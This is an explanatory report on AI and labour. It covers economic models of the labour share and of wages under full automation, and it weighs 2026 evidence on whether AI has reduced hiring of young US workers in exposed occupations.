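labour share ≤ human compute / (total compute + human compute)

Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations per second. At the lower figure, 8 billion people together perform 8 × 10²⁵ operations per second. He puts the capacity of today's computers at 10²¹ and the long-run maximum at 10⁵⁴.

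A newer estimate of today's compute is higher. Epoch AI calculates that by the end of 2025, chip designers had sold AI chips equivalent to 20.2 million of Nvidia's H100, a chip AI companies used widely in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* rates an H100 at about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, so the total is about 4 × 10²² operations per second.

| Total compute (operations per second) | Limit on labour share if a brain performs 10¹⁶ | Limit if a brain performs 10¹⁸ |
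|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ (Restrepo's figure for today) | 99.999% | Almost 100% |
| 4 × 10²² (AI chips sold by the end of 2025) | 99.95% | Almost 100% |
| 8 × 10²⁵ | 50% | 99% |
| 10³⁰ | 0.008% | 0.8% |

With the lower brain estimate, the limit reaches one half after about 16 doublings from Restrepo's starting figure, or 11 from the newer one. Computing capacity from AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, 11 doublings would take six to seven years.

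These numbers illustrate a long-run limit, not a forecast. The formula applies only once AI can do all bottleneck work, and until then people can earn extra because their skills are scarce. A limit near 100 per cent is also uninformative about a labour share that is already around 60 per cent. The inputs are rough too, because the 8 billion people include children and retired people, and an AI system may need far more or far less computation than a brain does for the same job. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* also warns that its figures rest on each chip's rated performance.

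### Whether workers would be better off

Restrepo argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before any AI existed. If they earned less, some of them could set up a zone without AI, produce as people did before, and raise total output. A competitive economy that already gets the most from its resources can't raise output this way, so total wages cannot have fallen. The clinic's staff earn ten treatments in total both before and after AI. But if everyone earned 0.5 beforehand, the diagnosticians have lost half their pay, and the nurses have gained what they lost.

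Restrepo acknowledges a weakness in this argument. People in the zone would also need land, energy and materials, and would have to outbid the AI economy for them. He expects the harm to be limited because AI would help expand the supply of energy and usable land.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, are much less certain than Restrepo that workers would benefit. Restrepo compares full automation with none, but the real transition starts from an economy that is already heavily automated. They point to historical evidence that wages fall when automation mostly affects workers' most expert tasks. They also question whether people would still be paid what they add to output if the owners of AI gained overwhelming political power.

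The route to full automation also matters for individual workers. Restrepo finds that if compute is scarce, employers automate gradually and total wages rise, even though some groups' wages fall for a time. If compute is plentiful and algorithms are the constraint, employers automate each task as soon as AI can do it. Workers whose last remaining task is automated this way take an immediate pay cut, because they lose the extra pay that their scarcity had brought them. Thompson and colleagues expect a mixture, with compute limiting the automation of some tasks and algorithms limiting that of others.

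Their other main objection is that Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given. The performance per dollar of ordinary microprocessors improved by 48 per cent a year between 1994 and 2004 but by only 8 per cent a year between 2008 and 2013. If chips improve slowly, compute can grow quickly only while companies keep spending more. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected in 2026 that, by the third quarter of that year, investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations. Better algorithms could partly make up for slower growth in compute. Between 2014 and 2023, they improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have.

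Thompson and colleagues also cite an estimate that people would remain cheaper than computer vision for decades at many tasks it can already do, even if automation costs halved every year. If automation stayed too expensive to justify more data centres, compute could stop growing, and the labour share would then stop falling.

Their criticism of the AGI premise is friendlier. Compute probably cannot replace athletes, because spectators care about human effort, but growth can still be unlimited if AI can do some set of tasks that sustains growth without the rest. Restrepo could therefore weaken this premise without changing much of the result.

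### Wages that rise and then collapse

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) look more closely at the years before full automation. They rank tasks by how much computation a machine needs to perform them. As technology improves, machines can do more complex tasks, and people move to the tasks machines can't yet do. The tasks are complements, meaning that more of one makes the others more valuable.

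At first, automation raises wages because machines produce more of what they can do, which makes the remaining human work more valuable. Later, wages fall because too many people compete for too few tasks. Labour stops being scarcer than capital once the automated share of tasks reaches K/(K + L), where K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labour, measured by how much work each can do. If the two are equal, this happens when machines can do half of all tasks. With ten times as much capital as labour, it happens at 10/11, or 91 per cent. In a simulation with that ratio, wages rise until machines can do about 80 per cent of tasks, and then fall by about 85 per cent.

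More capital postpones the collapse, so Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation and investment. They simulate four versions of it:

| Scenario | Pace of automation | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, and some tasks always remain | They rise almost in step with output, which grows by about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do every task after 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
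| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do every task after 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Machines take over many tasks quickly, and a long tail of hard tasks remains | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

In the baseline AGI scenario, output eventually grows by 18 per cent a year while wages stay flat. The scenario with a bout of automation shows that wages can fall even if full automation never happens, as *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) also notes. Korinek and Suh chose the 5- and 20-year dates from a range that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023, so the simulations are not evidence of when AGI will arrive.

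The simulations treat all workers as alike. In an extension with unequal skills, workers whose jobs machines cannot yet do earn more and more, but their number shrinks, and everyone else's pay falls to what a machine would earn. This split could go unnoticed in average wages for a long time. Another extension adds a policy that deliberately slows automation in the baseline scenario. Wages then keep growing, but the economy eventually produces only a small fraction of what it could have.

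### Models in which slow tasks hold back growth

Charles Jones calls the tasks that limit everything else "weak links". In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) notes that a desktop computer gives its user about 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive. A computer can solve a problem almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which problem to give it. American growth stayed at around 2 per cent a year, although the blog Conversable Economist (2026) observes that someone who had known in 1970 how cheap computing would become might have expected most workers to be obsolete by now.

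Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate how much weak links matter. Suppose AI made some tasks unlimited and free, and those tasks accounted for a share s of GDP. If all other work stayed the same, GDP would be multiplied by:

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is 0.3, unlimited free software would raise GDP by less than 1 per cent, because software is about 2 per cent of GDP. Unlimited cognitive work would raise GDP by less than a fifth, assuming it accounts for a third of GDP.

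These results are sensitive to σ. For cognitive work, GDP rises by 50 per cent if σ is 0.5 and more than triples if σ is 0.75. The formula also leaves out anything displaced workers might produce in other jobs.

Jones and Tonetti project growth with a model in which automation speeds up research, which then speeds up automation. In a simulation based on the past record of the whole American business sector, average income in 2060 is only 13 per cent higher than it would have been on the old trend. In a second simulation, all machines improve as fast as the computer industry's have. Growth then approaches 10 per cent a year by 2040, and income in the model becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

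The slower simulation depends on an unusual measurement. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks businesses had automated in each period, and from the answers estimated that machines' productivity at their tasks grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. If automation had really happened at half the rate ChatGPT reported, that minimum would drop to 0.1 points. The blogger Bayesian Investor (2026) thinks even the faster simulation is too slow, giving its growth rate in 2040 as 13 per cent but expecting at least 30 per cent because automation will come sooner. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the wider disagreement about growth to how seriously each side takes weak links.

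Jones and Tonetti also show that the labour share can depend on the last few per cent of tasks. If machines eventually do every task, capital receives all income, much as in Restrepo's model. But suppose people must always do 5 per cent of tasks, such as running a kindergarten classroom or calming a patient with dementia at night. Unlimited automation of the rest multiplies output by about 3.6, and growth slows to the rate at which people improve. The automated work becomes so cheap that nearly all income goes to labour.

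In the slower simulation, income follows almost the same path for 75 years whether or not machines can do the last tasks. Rising output and a stable labour share over the next few decades would therefore not show that workers are safe in the long run.

Weak links may also slow AI's effect on research. Jones and Tonetti cite work by Benjamin Jones suggesting that bottlenecks, such as experiments that still take time, could limit growth even when AI automates research and development.

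*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about the same weak links: in its model, they eventually cause wages to stagnate. When tasks are complements, the economy puts more effort into the ones that only people can do, which supports wages at first. But this work also generates data from which AI can learn to do it.

### Land, energy and demand for human-made services

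Restrepo's main results assume that compute and labour are the only scarce inputs. Korinek and Suh add a resource that nobody can produce more of, such as land or minerals. Without this fixed resource, wages in their business-as-usual scenario rise forever. If the resource's owners receive 10 per cent of income, wages peak after about 10 years, and labour stops being scarcer than capital after 25 years.

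Once labour is no longer scarce, further growth makes workers poorer. In Korinek and Suh's formula, a tenfold rise in capital and labour together lowers the wage by about a fifth and makes the owners of the fixed resource almost eight times richer. This is one way to reach absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to afford necessities in a rich economy. How serious this is depends on which resources stay fixed. Chip factories and power plants are scarce now, but companies can build more of them.

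Demand for human-made services has the opposite effect. If people always wanted a human priest, judge or musician, some jobs would survive even if machines could do them better. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and find that wages would keep growing if there were enough of them. The opening example, in which pay rose from 60 to 100 while the labour share fell to 10 per cent, could describe such an economy. People would need to spend only a tenth of a much larger income on human work.

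Researchers disagree about whether demand would be that strong. Thompson and colleagues note that people tend to spend a larger share of their income on healthcare, education and entertainment as they get richer, and that some may want to work for its own sake. Restrepo replies in his slides that human artists and athletes would compete with AI-generated entertainment, and that even a very highly valued art form would raise wages only for a few stars. Korinek and Suh add that robots might become hard to tell from human workers, and that human judges may become difficult to justify if AI judges are clearly fairer.

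Surveys about whether people prefer human services are weak evidence here, because respondents do not have to pay for the services they say they prefer. Data on what people spend would be more informative, especially where an AI service of similar quality costs much less.

### Who owns the capital

These wage results don't measure how well people would live, since people can also receive income from capital. Korinek and Suh assume a single representative household that does all the work and owns all the machines. When wages collapse in their model, the household grows richer. A family with no savings would lose its wages and have no income from capital to replace them.

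In the clinic with 4,000 units of compute, the 20 staff earn wages worth 10 treatments in total. If they owned the compute in equal shares, each would receive another 50 treatments, whereas if an outside company owned it, they would receive only their wages. The technology and wages are the same in both cases.

Epoch AI estimates that, at the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the AI compute it tracks, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Ownership figures alone don't show who receives the income, because the companies have shareholders and rent out much of their capacity. An assessor would need to trace returns through shares and pension funds to households.

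Restrepo mentions two remedies: paying a universal income from the gains, and treating compute as a public resource, like land, and sharing the returns with everyone. Both could replace lost wages, but none of these models covers whether they would preserve people's political influence.

### The assumptions and how to test them

Several of these observations are possible now, though data on current employment cannot settle the long-run assumptions on their own.

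| Assumption | Result it drives | Observation that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do every bottleneck task with a finite amount of compute | The labour share tends to zero | Whether essential work such as elder care and electrical repair still needs people after years of heavy investment in automating it |
| Compute grows without bound | Output grows without more human work | Installed compute, the price of a given amount of computing power, and whether AI revenue covers the cost of data centres |
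| People and compute are the only scarce inputs | Workers as a group do not lose from AI | Prices of land, electricity and minerals compared with wages |
| Tasks are poor substitutes for one another (low σ) | Partial automation raises output only slightly | Whether spending on automated tasks shrinks as a share of GDP when they become cheaper |
| Investment keeps pace with automation | Wages rise, or recover after a fall | Pay in the occupations that displaced workers move into |
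| Wages adjust until everyone has work | AI causes no unemployment | How long displaced workers search, and how many leave the workforce |
| People keep paying for human-made services | Wages can rise even if machines can do all work | The share of spending on human services where a cheaper AI service is as good |
| Everyone owns some capital | Falling wages need not make people poorer | The share of capital income that goes to the poorer half of households |

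## Measuring AI's effect on jobs from current data

Most economists who study the question agree that AI had not caused mass layoffs in the United States by autumn 2026, but they disagree about its effect on hiring. Payroll records show employment weakening among young people in the occupations most exposed to AI, while household surveys show no clear rise in unemployment among new graduates. Other changes in the economy could also have led employers to hire fewer beginners.

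### How exposure scores work

Economists cannot observe what today's economy would be like without AI, so they compare people whose jobs AI could affect with people whose jobs it mostly cannot. They sort occupations by exposure scores, which estimate how much of the work current AI could do or speed up. *AI and Labor Market Trends* (Chandar, 2026) summarizes the method as asking which tasks a job involves and how well AI can do them. If AI could do six of a job's ten equally important tasks, a simple score would be 0.6. Mathematicians, court reporters and proofreaders are among the most exposed.

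Jobs with high exposure scores won't necessarily be lost. Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost—and Those It May Disrupt* (2026) gives the example of customer service representatives and interior designers, who are both exposed to AI. Designers' work is less structured and often requires site visits, so AI is more likely to help them than to replace them.

Most scores also don't measure whether anyone uses AI for the work. The Anthropic Economic Index does, by counting the tasks people ask Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to do. The index separates conversations in which Claude does a task from those in which it helps a person do it, but covers only Anthropic's users.

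### A difference-in-differences example

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks employment from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment fell by 11 per cent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by 10 per cent in the other three fifths.

A difference-in-differences estimate subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the exposed group. With both groups set to 100 at the start, the exposed group ends at 89 and the comparison group at 110, so the estimate is (89 − 100) − (110 − 100) = −21 points. If the exposed group had grown as fast as the comparison group, it would have reached 110. It ended 19 per cent below that, which is the figure the study reports.

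This measures AI's effect only if the two groups would have grown equally without AI. Other comparison groups from the same data give other answers:

| Comparison group | Growth of that group | Shortfall of young exposed workers |
|---|---|---|
| None (their own number in November 2022) | 0% | 11% |
| Less exposed workers in the slowest-growing age group | 5% | 15% |
| Everyone in the sample | 6% | 16% |
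| Less exposed workers aged 22–25 | 10% | 19% |
| Exposed workers aged 35–49 | About 10% | 19% |
| Less exposed workers in the fastest-growing age group | 16% | 23% |

Comparisons with two of the groups give 19 per cent, but they rule out different causes. Comparing young people with each other rules out anything that hurt all of them equally, such as a general reluctance to hire beginners. Comparing exposed workers of different ages rules out anything that hurt exposed occupations at every age, such as a slump in the technology industry. Neither comparison rules out a change that hurt only young people in exposed jobs, as remote work could have done if managers found beginners hard to train at a distance.

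The choice of comparison group can reverse the result. Suppose unemployment rises from 5 to 7 per cent among recent graduates, from 2 to 3 per cent among older graduates, and from 9 to 12 per cent among young people without degrees. The rise for recent graduates is 1 percentage point larger than for older graduates but 1 point smaller than for young people without degrees. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* compares young graduates with young workers without degrees. Unemployment rose in both groups over three years, and the institute concludes that AI is probably not the cause. That conclusion depends on AI having little effect on the jobs that people without degrees do.

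AI can also change the comparison group by moving workers into less exposed jobs. For every 100 young workers in the Stanford sample in November 2022, about 57 had exposed jobs and 43 had less exposed ones. By June 2026, the numbers were about 51 and 47. Suppose three of those 47 would have had exposed jobs if AI did not exist. Without them, the less exposed group would have grown by 3 per cent, and the shortfall would be about 14 per cent instead of 19. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no meaningful change in how often workers switch between exposure groups, but a graduate whose first job is a less exposed one does not count as a switch.

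An event study repeats the comparison month by month to show when a gap opened. Among young workers, employment in the most exposed occupations gained about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, because office work held up better during the pandemic. It then lost about 30 points. An analyst who measured from the mid-2020 peak could attribute the whole fall to AI, but 13 of those points only reversed the pandemic gain. The other 17 left the most exposed occupations below their pre-pandemic position relative to the least exposed, and nearly all of that decline came after ChatGPT's release.

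### The Stanford payroll study

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) uses records from ADP, which handles payroll for one in six American workers. The main sample contains 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees at firms that ADP served every month from January 2021 to June 2026. Few other sources combine monthly records with workers' ages and occupations on this scale.

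After ChatGPT's release, employment grew by 6 per cent across the whole sample and by 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Richardson's *Canaries Dashboard* reports that in the year to July 2026, employment grew by 0.1 per cent in the most exposed occupations and 1.1 per cent in the least exposed. These figures suggest slower growth in the most exposed occupations rather than mass displacement.

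The shortfall for young workers grew from 15 per cent in July 2025 to 19 per cent in June 2026, while experienced workers had no comparable gap. The shortfall arose because employers hired fewer young people. Young workers also became less likely to leave their jobs, and this likelihood fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in others, whereas a wave of dismissals would have raised it. Base pay hardly differed by exposure, although the records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in highly paid exposed jobs.

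The best evidence that AI is involved comes from how people use it. When an occupation scored one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between occupations) on AI use that replaces human work, young workers' employment grew about 10 percentage points less. The effect shrank with age. There was no similar decline in occupations where AI mostly assists people, and employment in them rose slightly for workers over 40. Young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs also fell most, by about 19 per cent, in the states with the heaviest use of Claude for their size.

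However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as correlations, and two of their own checks, one of them for education, weaken the case considerably. Young workers' employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell by 18 points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap to 9 points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well reduces it to 8 points, with a margin of error that runs from a fall of 19 points to a rise of 3.

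It isn't clear which estimate is better. If graduates' prospects worsened because the pandemic disrupted their education, the smaller estimate is closer to AI's effect. But AI is good at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, so adjusting for education may remove part of the effect the study is meant to measure.

The other check compares ADP's records with the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 points in the ADP sample but only 2 points in the survey, too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources agree closely in professional, information and financial services. They disagree most in education, health and public administration, where the most exposed jobs lost ground slightly in ADP's data but gained 25 points in the survey. Changes in how the Census Bureau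 weights the survey may explain part of the difference. ADP's sample also over-represents large firms, so some of the young workers missing from its data may have found similar jobs at small ones.

The headline result has also changed between versions. Earlier versions emphasised a regression that adjusted for shocks to individual firms, and reported a decline of 13 per cent and then 16 per cent. The August 2026 version emphasises the simpler comparison. The regression was more sensitive to corrections in the data, such as changes to how the team filled in the 30 per cent of job titles that were missing.

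### Rival explanations

Several other changes hit the same workers at about the same time. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the main ones:

| Rival cause | How it could produce the gap | What the test found |
|---|---|---|
| Interest rates, which rose from March 2022 | Firms that pay more to borrow hire fewer people | Adjusting for it leaves the gap at 18 points, but the measure of sensitivity to interest rates may fit offices poorly |
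| Over-hiring during the pandemic | Firms with too many staff stop recruiting | The gap should have stabilised in late 2022, when the boom had unwound, but it widened for over three more years |
| Remote work | Beginners learn less when colleagues are not in the office | Adjusting for it reduces the gap to 15 points, and a gap also appears in jobs that people cannot do from home |
| A 2022 tax change | Firms could no longer deduct software development costs immediately, so developers became more expensive | The gap persists without technology firms and computer occupations |

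Remote work remains the most disputed of these. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements and found that it accounts for much of the link between AI exposure and weak hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis as closely as they could on ADP's records, and AI exposure still predicted fewer young hires. OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) reports an analysis by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that also favours remote work over AI as the explanation.

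The economist David Deming told OPB that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release. If he is right, AI could not have started the decline, but it could have prolonged it. The figures in Employ America's *Don’t Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment* are consistent with both an earlier cause and a later effect of AI. Recent graduates' lead over all workers in the employment rate peaked in summer 2021. It shrank by 0.6 percentage points before ChatGPT's release and by another percentage point in the following year.

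Another way to test for rival causes is to look for the same harm where AI could not have caused it. The Roosevelt Institute's *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn't Happened* (2026) does this with teenagers' summer jobs and finds a marked slowdown in sectors that AI hardly affects. Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the US Labor Market?* attributes slower job growth since mid-2025 to a fall in immigration and uncertainty about tariffs. Neither cause would explain why occupations exposed to AI did worse than others, but both show why a count of missing jobs needs a comparison group.

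### Unemployment among new graduates

If AI were shutting beginners out of work altogether, unemployment should rise when each year's students graduate. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for this rise in the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey used to calculate the official unemployment rate. They studied people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and were no longer enrolled in education. This group's unemployment rate is nearly two percentage points higher in summer than in the rest of the year, so Fairlie and Wu compared June to August 2026 with the same months in the previous four years.

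Fairlie and Wu found no unusual jump in unemployment among recent graduates, and no significant rise compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees. The official rate leaves out people who want a job but are not actively looking, whom Fairlie and Wu call the "sidelined unemployed". Including them adds almost two percentage points to graduates' unemployment rate, but the rate still did not rise significantly in 2026. When they compared occupations, they found some evidence linking higher unemployment in 2026 to the availability of remote work.

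This is good evidence against a sudden crisis for the class of 2026, but weaker evidence against a gradual effect. The baseline years run from 2022 to 2025, so if AI had already reduced hiring in 2024, the baseline includes part of the harm. A graduate who takes a job in a café counts as employed, and one who starts a master's degree because they can't find a job drops out of the sample. The survey is also small for this purpose, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found it very noisy when they divided young people by occupation.

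### The labour market as a whole

The Budget Lab at Yale University has tracked AI's effect on the whole workforce since 2025. Its analysis of 14 October 2026 found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Changes in the mix of occupations also had not clearly followed AI's arrival. Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds* reports that the lab found the mix shifting slightly faster than it did after the spread of computers in the 1980s and the internet in the 1990s, but broadly in line with those cases. The lab's first study found that some of the shift began before ChatGPT, according to Built In's *The Job Market Might Be a Mess*.

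Such a broad measure could easily miss the Stanford result. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10 per cent of the ADP sample, and 57 per cent of them had exposed jobs. A 21-point gap for those in exposed jobs amounts to at most 0.10 × 0.57 × 21, or about 1.2 per cent of all employment. For a similar reason, Berger (2026), in *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, warns against using broad totals to judge AI's effect. He also notes that software developers' share of American employment rose over the past year, even though AI has changed their work more than most.

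The largest estimate of missing jobs comes from *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, which the Burning Glass Institute published with the group RAISE US in November 2026 (summarised in Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs by the institute's definition, 1.5 million fewer than the 33.4 million it would have if growth had continued on its 2005–19 path. The report attributes this gap to people employers never hired, not to layoffs. White-collar employment has fallen by 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs.

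About half of the 1.5 million jobs therefore existed in 2023. The rest are jobs that the old trend predicted but employers never created, so that part of the estimate is only as reliable as the trend. If white-collar employment was going to grow about 0.7 percentage points a year more slowly after 2019 anyway, for instance because the workforce was ageing, there would be no gap. The report says that interest rates and the end of pandemic hiring may have contributed.

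Its figures on job advertisements are more specific to AI. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of advertisements in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 per cent below its average for 2021–26, while the share in the economy as a whole was almost unchanged. This fits the Stanford finding about hiring, though firms can hire without advertising and can leave advertised jobs unfilled.

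Goldman Sachs economists estimated a much smaller effect in April 2026. In their estimate, AI had reduced American job growth by about 16,000 jobs a month over the previous year and raised the unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage points. The monthly figure combines a gain of about 9,000 jobs in occupations where AI helps workers with an implied loss of about 25,000 where it replaces them. It only partly counts hiring for data centre construction and the extra demand that higher productivity creates, so the economists think the real net loss was probably smaller.

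Goldman's later work finds the effects in particular industries. PYMNTS's *Goldman Finds Entry-Level Workers More Vulnerable to AI Displacement* reports that in August the bank concluded from data for several countries that the harm to hiring was clearly visible but "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers". *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that by December the bank's analyst Sarah Dong had listed marketing, graphic design, customer service and technology among the affected industries. A memo from October also named finance, telecommunications and administrative services. Some of these industries hired heavily during the pandemic, so their current weakness is not necessarily due to AI.

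*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), from the investment firm Apollo, found almost the reverse of the Stanford pattern. It compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using data on how people use Claude. After 2023, real wage growth was 6.7 per cent lower in heavily exposed occupations, but employment showed no detectable change. The employment result covers workers of all ages, so it could hide a fall among young workers offset by gains among older ones. The wage result is harder to reconcile with ADP's records, which show little difference in base pay.

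### Layoffs that employers and workers attribute to AI

Counting the layoffs that companies attribute to AI when they announce them seems simpler than any of these comparisons. Wilkins reports Dong's count of about 1,200 such layoffs in October 2026 and 208,000 since May 2023, an average of about 5,000 a month. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that American employers laid off 1.6 million people in September 2026, so companies blame AI for only about 0.3 per cent of layoffs.

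Workers blame AI for job losses much more often than companies do. *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a survey of 1,250 American workers that the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned in summer 2026. About 3 per cent said they had lost a job because of AI since 2023. American payrolls include about 160 million people, so 3 per cent would be nearly 5 million, more than 20 times the companies' figure. But fewer than 40 respondents gave this answer, and sampling error alone means the true share could be anywhere from 2 to 4 per cent. In the same survey, 6 per cent said they had found a job that did not exist before AI, and 9 per cent linked a promotion to it.

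An assessor shouldn't rely on either figure. A company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, since investors may prefer that explanation to weak sales, or it may avoid mentioning AI for fear of bad publicity. A dismissed worker rarely knows what the employer would have done without AI. If AI mainly reduces hiring, most of the people it affects have no layoff to report, and they can't know about jobs that employers decided not to advertise.

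### Why the studies disagree

The main studies differ in what they count and what they compare it with:

| Study | Data | Outcome | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Payroll records | Employment of young people in exposed jobs | Less exposed jobs since November 2022 |
| Fairlie and Wu | Household survey | Unemployment among recent graduates | The previous four summers, older graduates and young non-graduates |
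| Yale Budget Lab | Workforce statistics and measures of AI use | Total employment, unemployment and the mix of occupations | Less exposed workers and earlier technologies |
| Burning Glass Institute | Employment totals and job advertisements | Number of white-collar jobs | The 2005–19 trend |
| Goldman Sachs | Employment data and scores for substitution and assistance | Monthly job growth and unemployment | Growth expected without AI |

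Many of the results are compatible. In the Stanford sample, young people's employment fell by only 2 per cent overall, because growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the fall in exposed ones. If young people who would once have become junior programmers now work in shops or clinics, the Stanford gap between exposed and less exposed jobs widens while graduate unemployment barely moves. Goldman's estimate of 16,000 jobs a month adds up to about 190,000 a year, or 0.1 per cent of payrolls, too small a change for a household survey to detect.

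The same reasoning explains why unemployment by occupation shows little effect from AI. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, finds that unemployment is rising no faster in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed. Unemployment statistics usually assign people to the last occupation they worked in, so a graduate who never got a first job is not counted under any occupation.

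Effects may also appear sooner in some kinds of work, such as freelancing, because a firm can stop hiring freelancers without laying anyone off. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study of one online platform where, four months after ChatGPT's release, writing jobs had fallen by 2 per cent and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2 per cent. Another study found a sharp fall in demand for freelance writing and translation but a 24 per cent rise for machine learning programming. But national studies from Denmark and the United States found no clear effect on total employment.

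Even after allowing for these differences, ADP's records and the American Community Survey show different results for nearly the same measure, so at least one of them does not represent the country's young workers well. Researchers also still disagree about how much of the gap predates AI. Stanford Digital Economy Lab cites a study by Tucker, based on government records, which found that exposed industries hired fewer young people straight after ChatGPT's release. Part of that decline may have begun earlier.

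On this evidence, AI has probably reduced the hiring of beginners in some office occupations, including software development and customer service. The size of the national decline in such hiring is uncertain, and remote work could account for a substantial part of it.

### Which workers could adapt to losing a job

The harm from losing a job depends on how well the worker can adapt. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) presents an index of this ability for 356 occupations, which employ 95.9 per cent of American workers. The index combines workers' savings, their age, the number of jobs available nearby and how well their skills transfer to other work.

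Workers in jobs highly exposed to AI tend to be better able than average to adapt to losing them, according to *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). Of the 37.1 million people in the most exposed quarter of the workforce, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-median capacity to adapt. Many are well-paid professionals in large cities. But by the most recent count, 6.1 million people work in occupations with high exposure and low capacity to adapt. Most of them do clerical and administrative work, and 86 per cent are women.

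The 6.1 million figure is not a forecast of job losses. The index uses averages for each occupation, so it counts a secretary with a wealthy family as vulnerable but not a lawyer with large debts and no savings. It also covers only people who already have an occupation, which leaves out the young people whom employers are failing to hire, who may have few savings and little transferable experience.

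The index would be most misleading if AI spread to many occupations at once. An accountant's skills may transfer easily to financial analysis today, but that does not help if AI is taking over both jobs, and savings would only postpone the problem. To use the index for more capable AI, a researcher would have to recalculate it without the occupations that AI could also do.

### What current data can reveal about more capable AI

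Current data can show which workers AI affects first and how employers respond. So far, employers seem to be hiring fewer people rather than dismissing more, but this may depend on the state of the economy. The share of Americans in routine jobs fell in steps during past recessions and did not recover, and Lichtenberg reports that Goldman expects AI's effects to accelerate in the same way. A labour market with little hiring and few layoffs could therefore change quickly in the next recession, even if AI did not improve.

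Current data can't show what happens when AI can do nearly everything. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge from textbooks and written procedures more easily than knowledge from practice. If so, experienced workers are doing well because current AI can't easily replace what they learned on the job. Their position could worsen once AI can, as in the economic models where wages rise and then collapse.

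Difference-in-differences also stops working as AI improves, because it needs a comparison group that AI does not affect. If AI cut employment by 20 per cent in every occupation, employment would fall equally in the exposed and less exposed groups, and the estimated effect would be zero. As exposure spreads, researchers will have to rely more on total employment, hours and the labour share, although other causes are hardest to rule out for these measures.

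Better data could settle much of the present dispute. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the ideal source would be frequent records of every job in the country, with each worker's age and occupation. These would show whether young people missing from ADP's client firms have found similar work elsewhere. Researchers also need to know which firms use AI, and for what. ADP withholds its clients' names, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues cannot link ADP's records to data on AI use by individual firms.

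Even with that link, comparing firms that use AI with firms that do not could mislead, since fast-growing firms may be more likely to adopt it. An experiment would be more convincing. A software company planning to release an AI agent to 2,000 business customers could give it to a random half of them a year early, and researchers could compare how many beginners each half hired. This would measure the effect on hiring at those firms but not at their competitors, which might hire the people those firms turned away.

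The rival explanations also make different predictions, which researchers could write down before the next data arrive, together with the comparison group and starting date they intend to use:

| If the main cause is | The gap for young workers should |
|---|---|
| High interest rates or earlier over-hiring | Narrow as borrowing gets cheaper and firms return to normal staffing |
| Remote work | Narrow where staff return to the office, however much AI the firm uses |
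| Disrupted education during the pandemic | Shrink as students whose schooling the pandemic hardly affected start to graduate |
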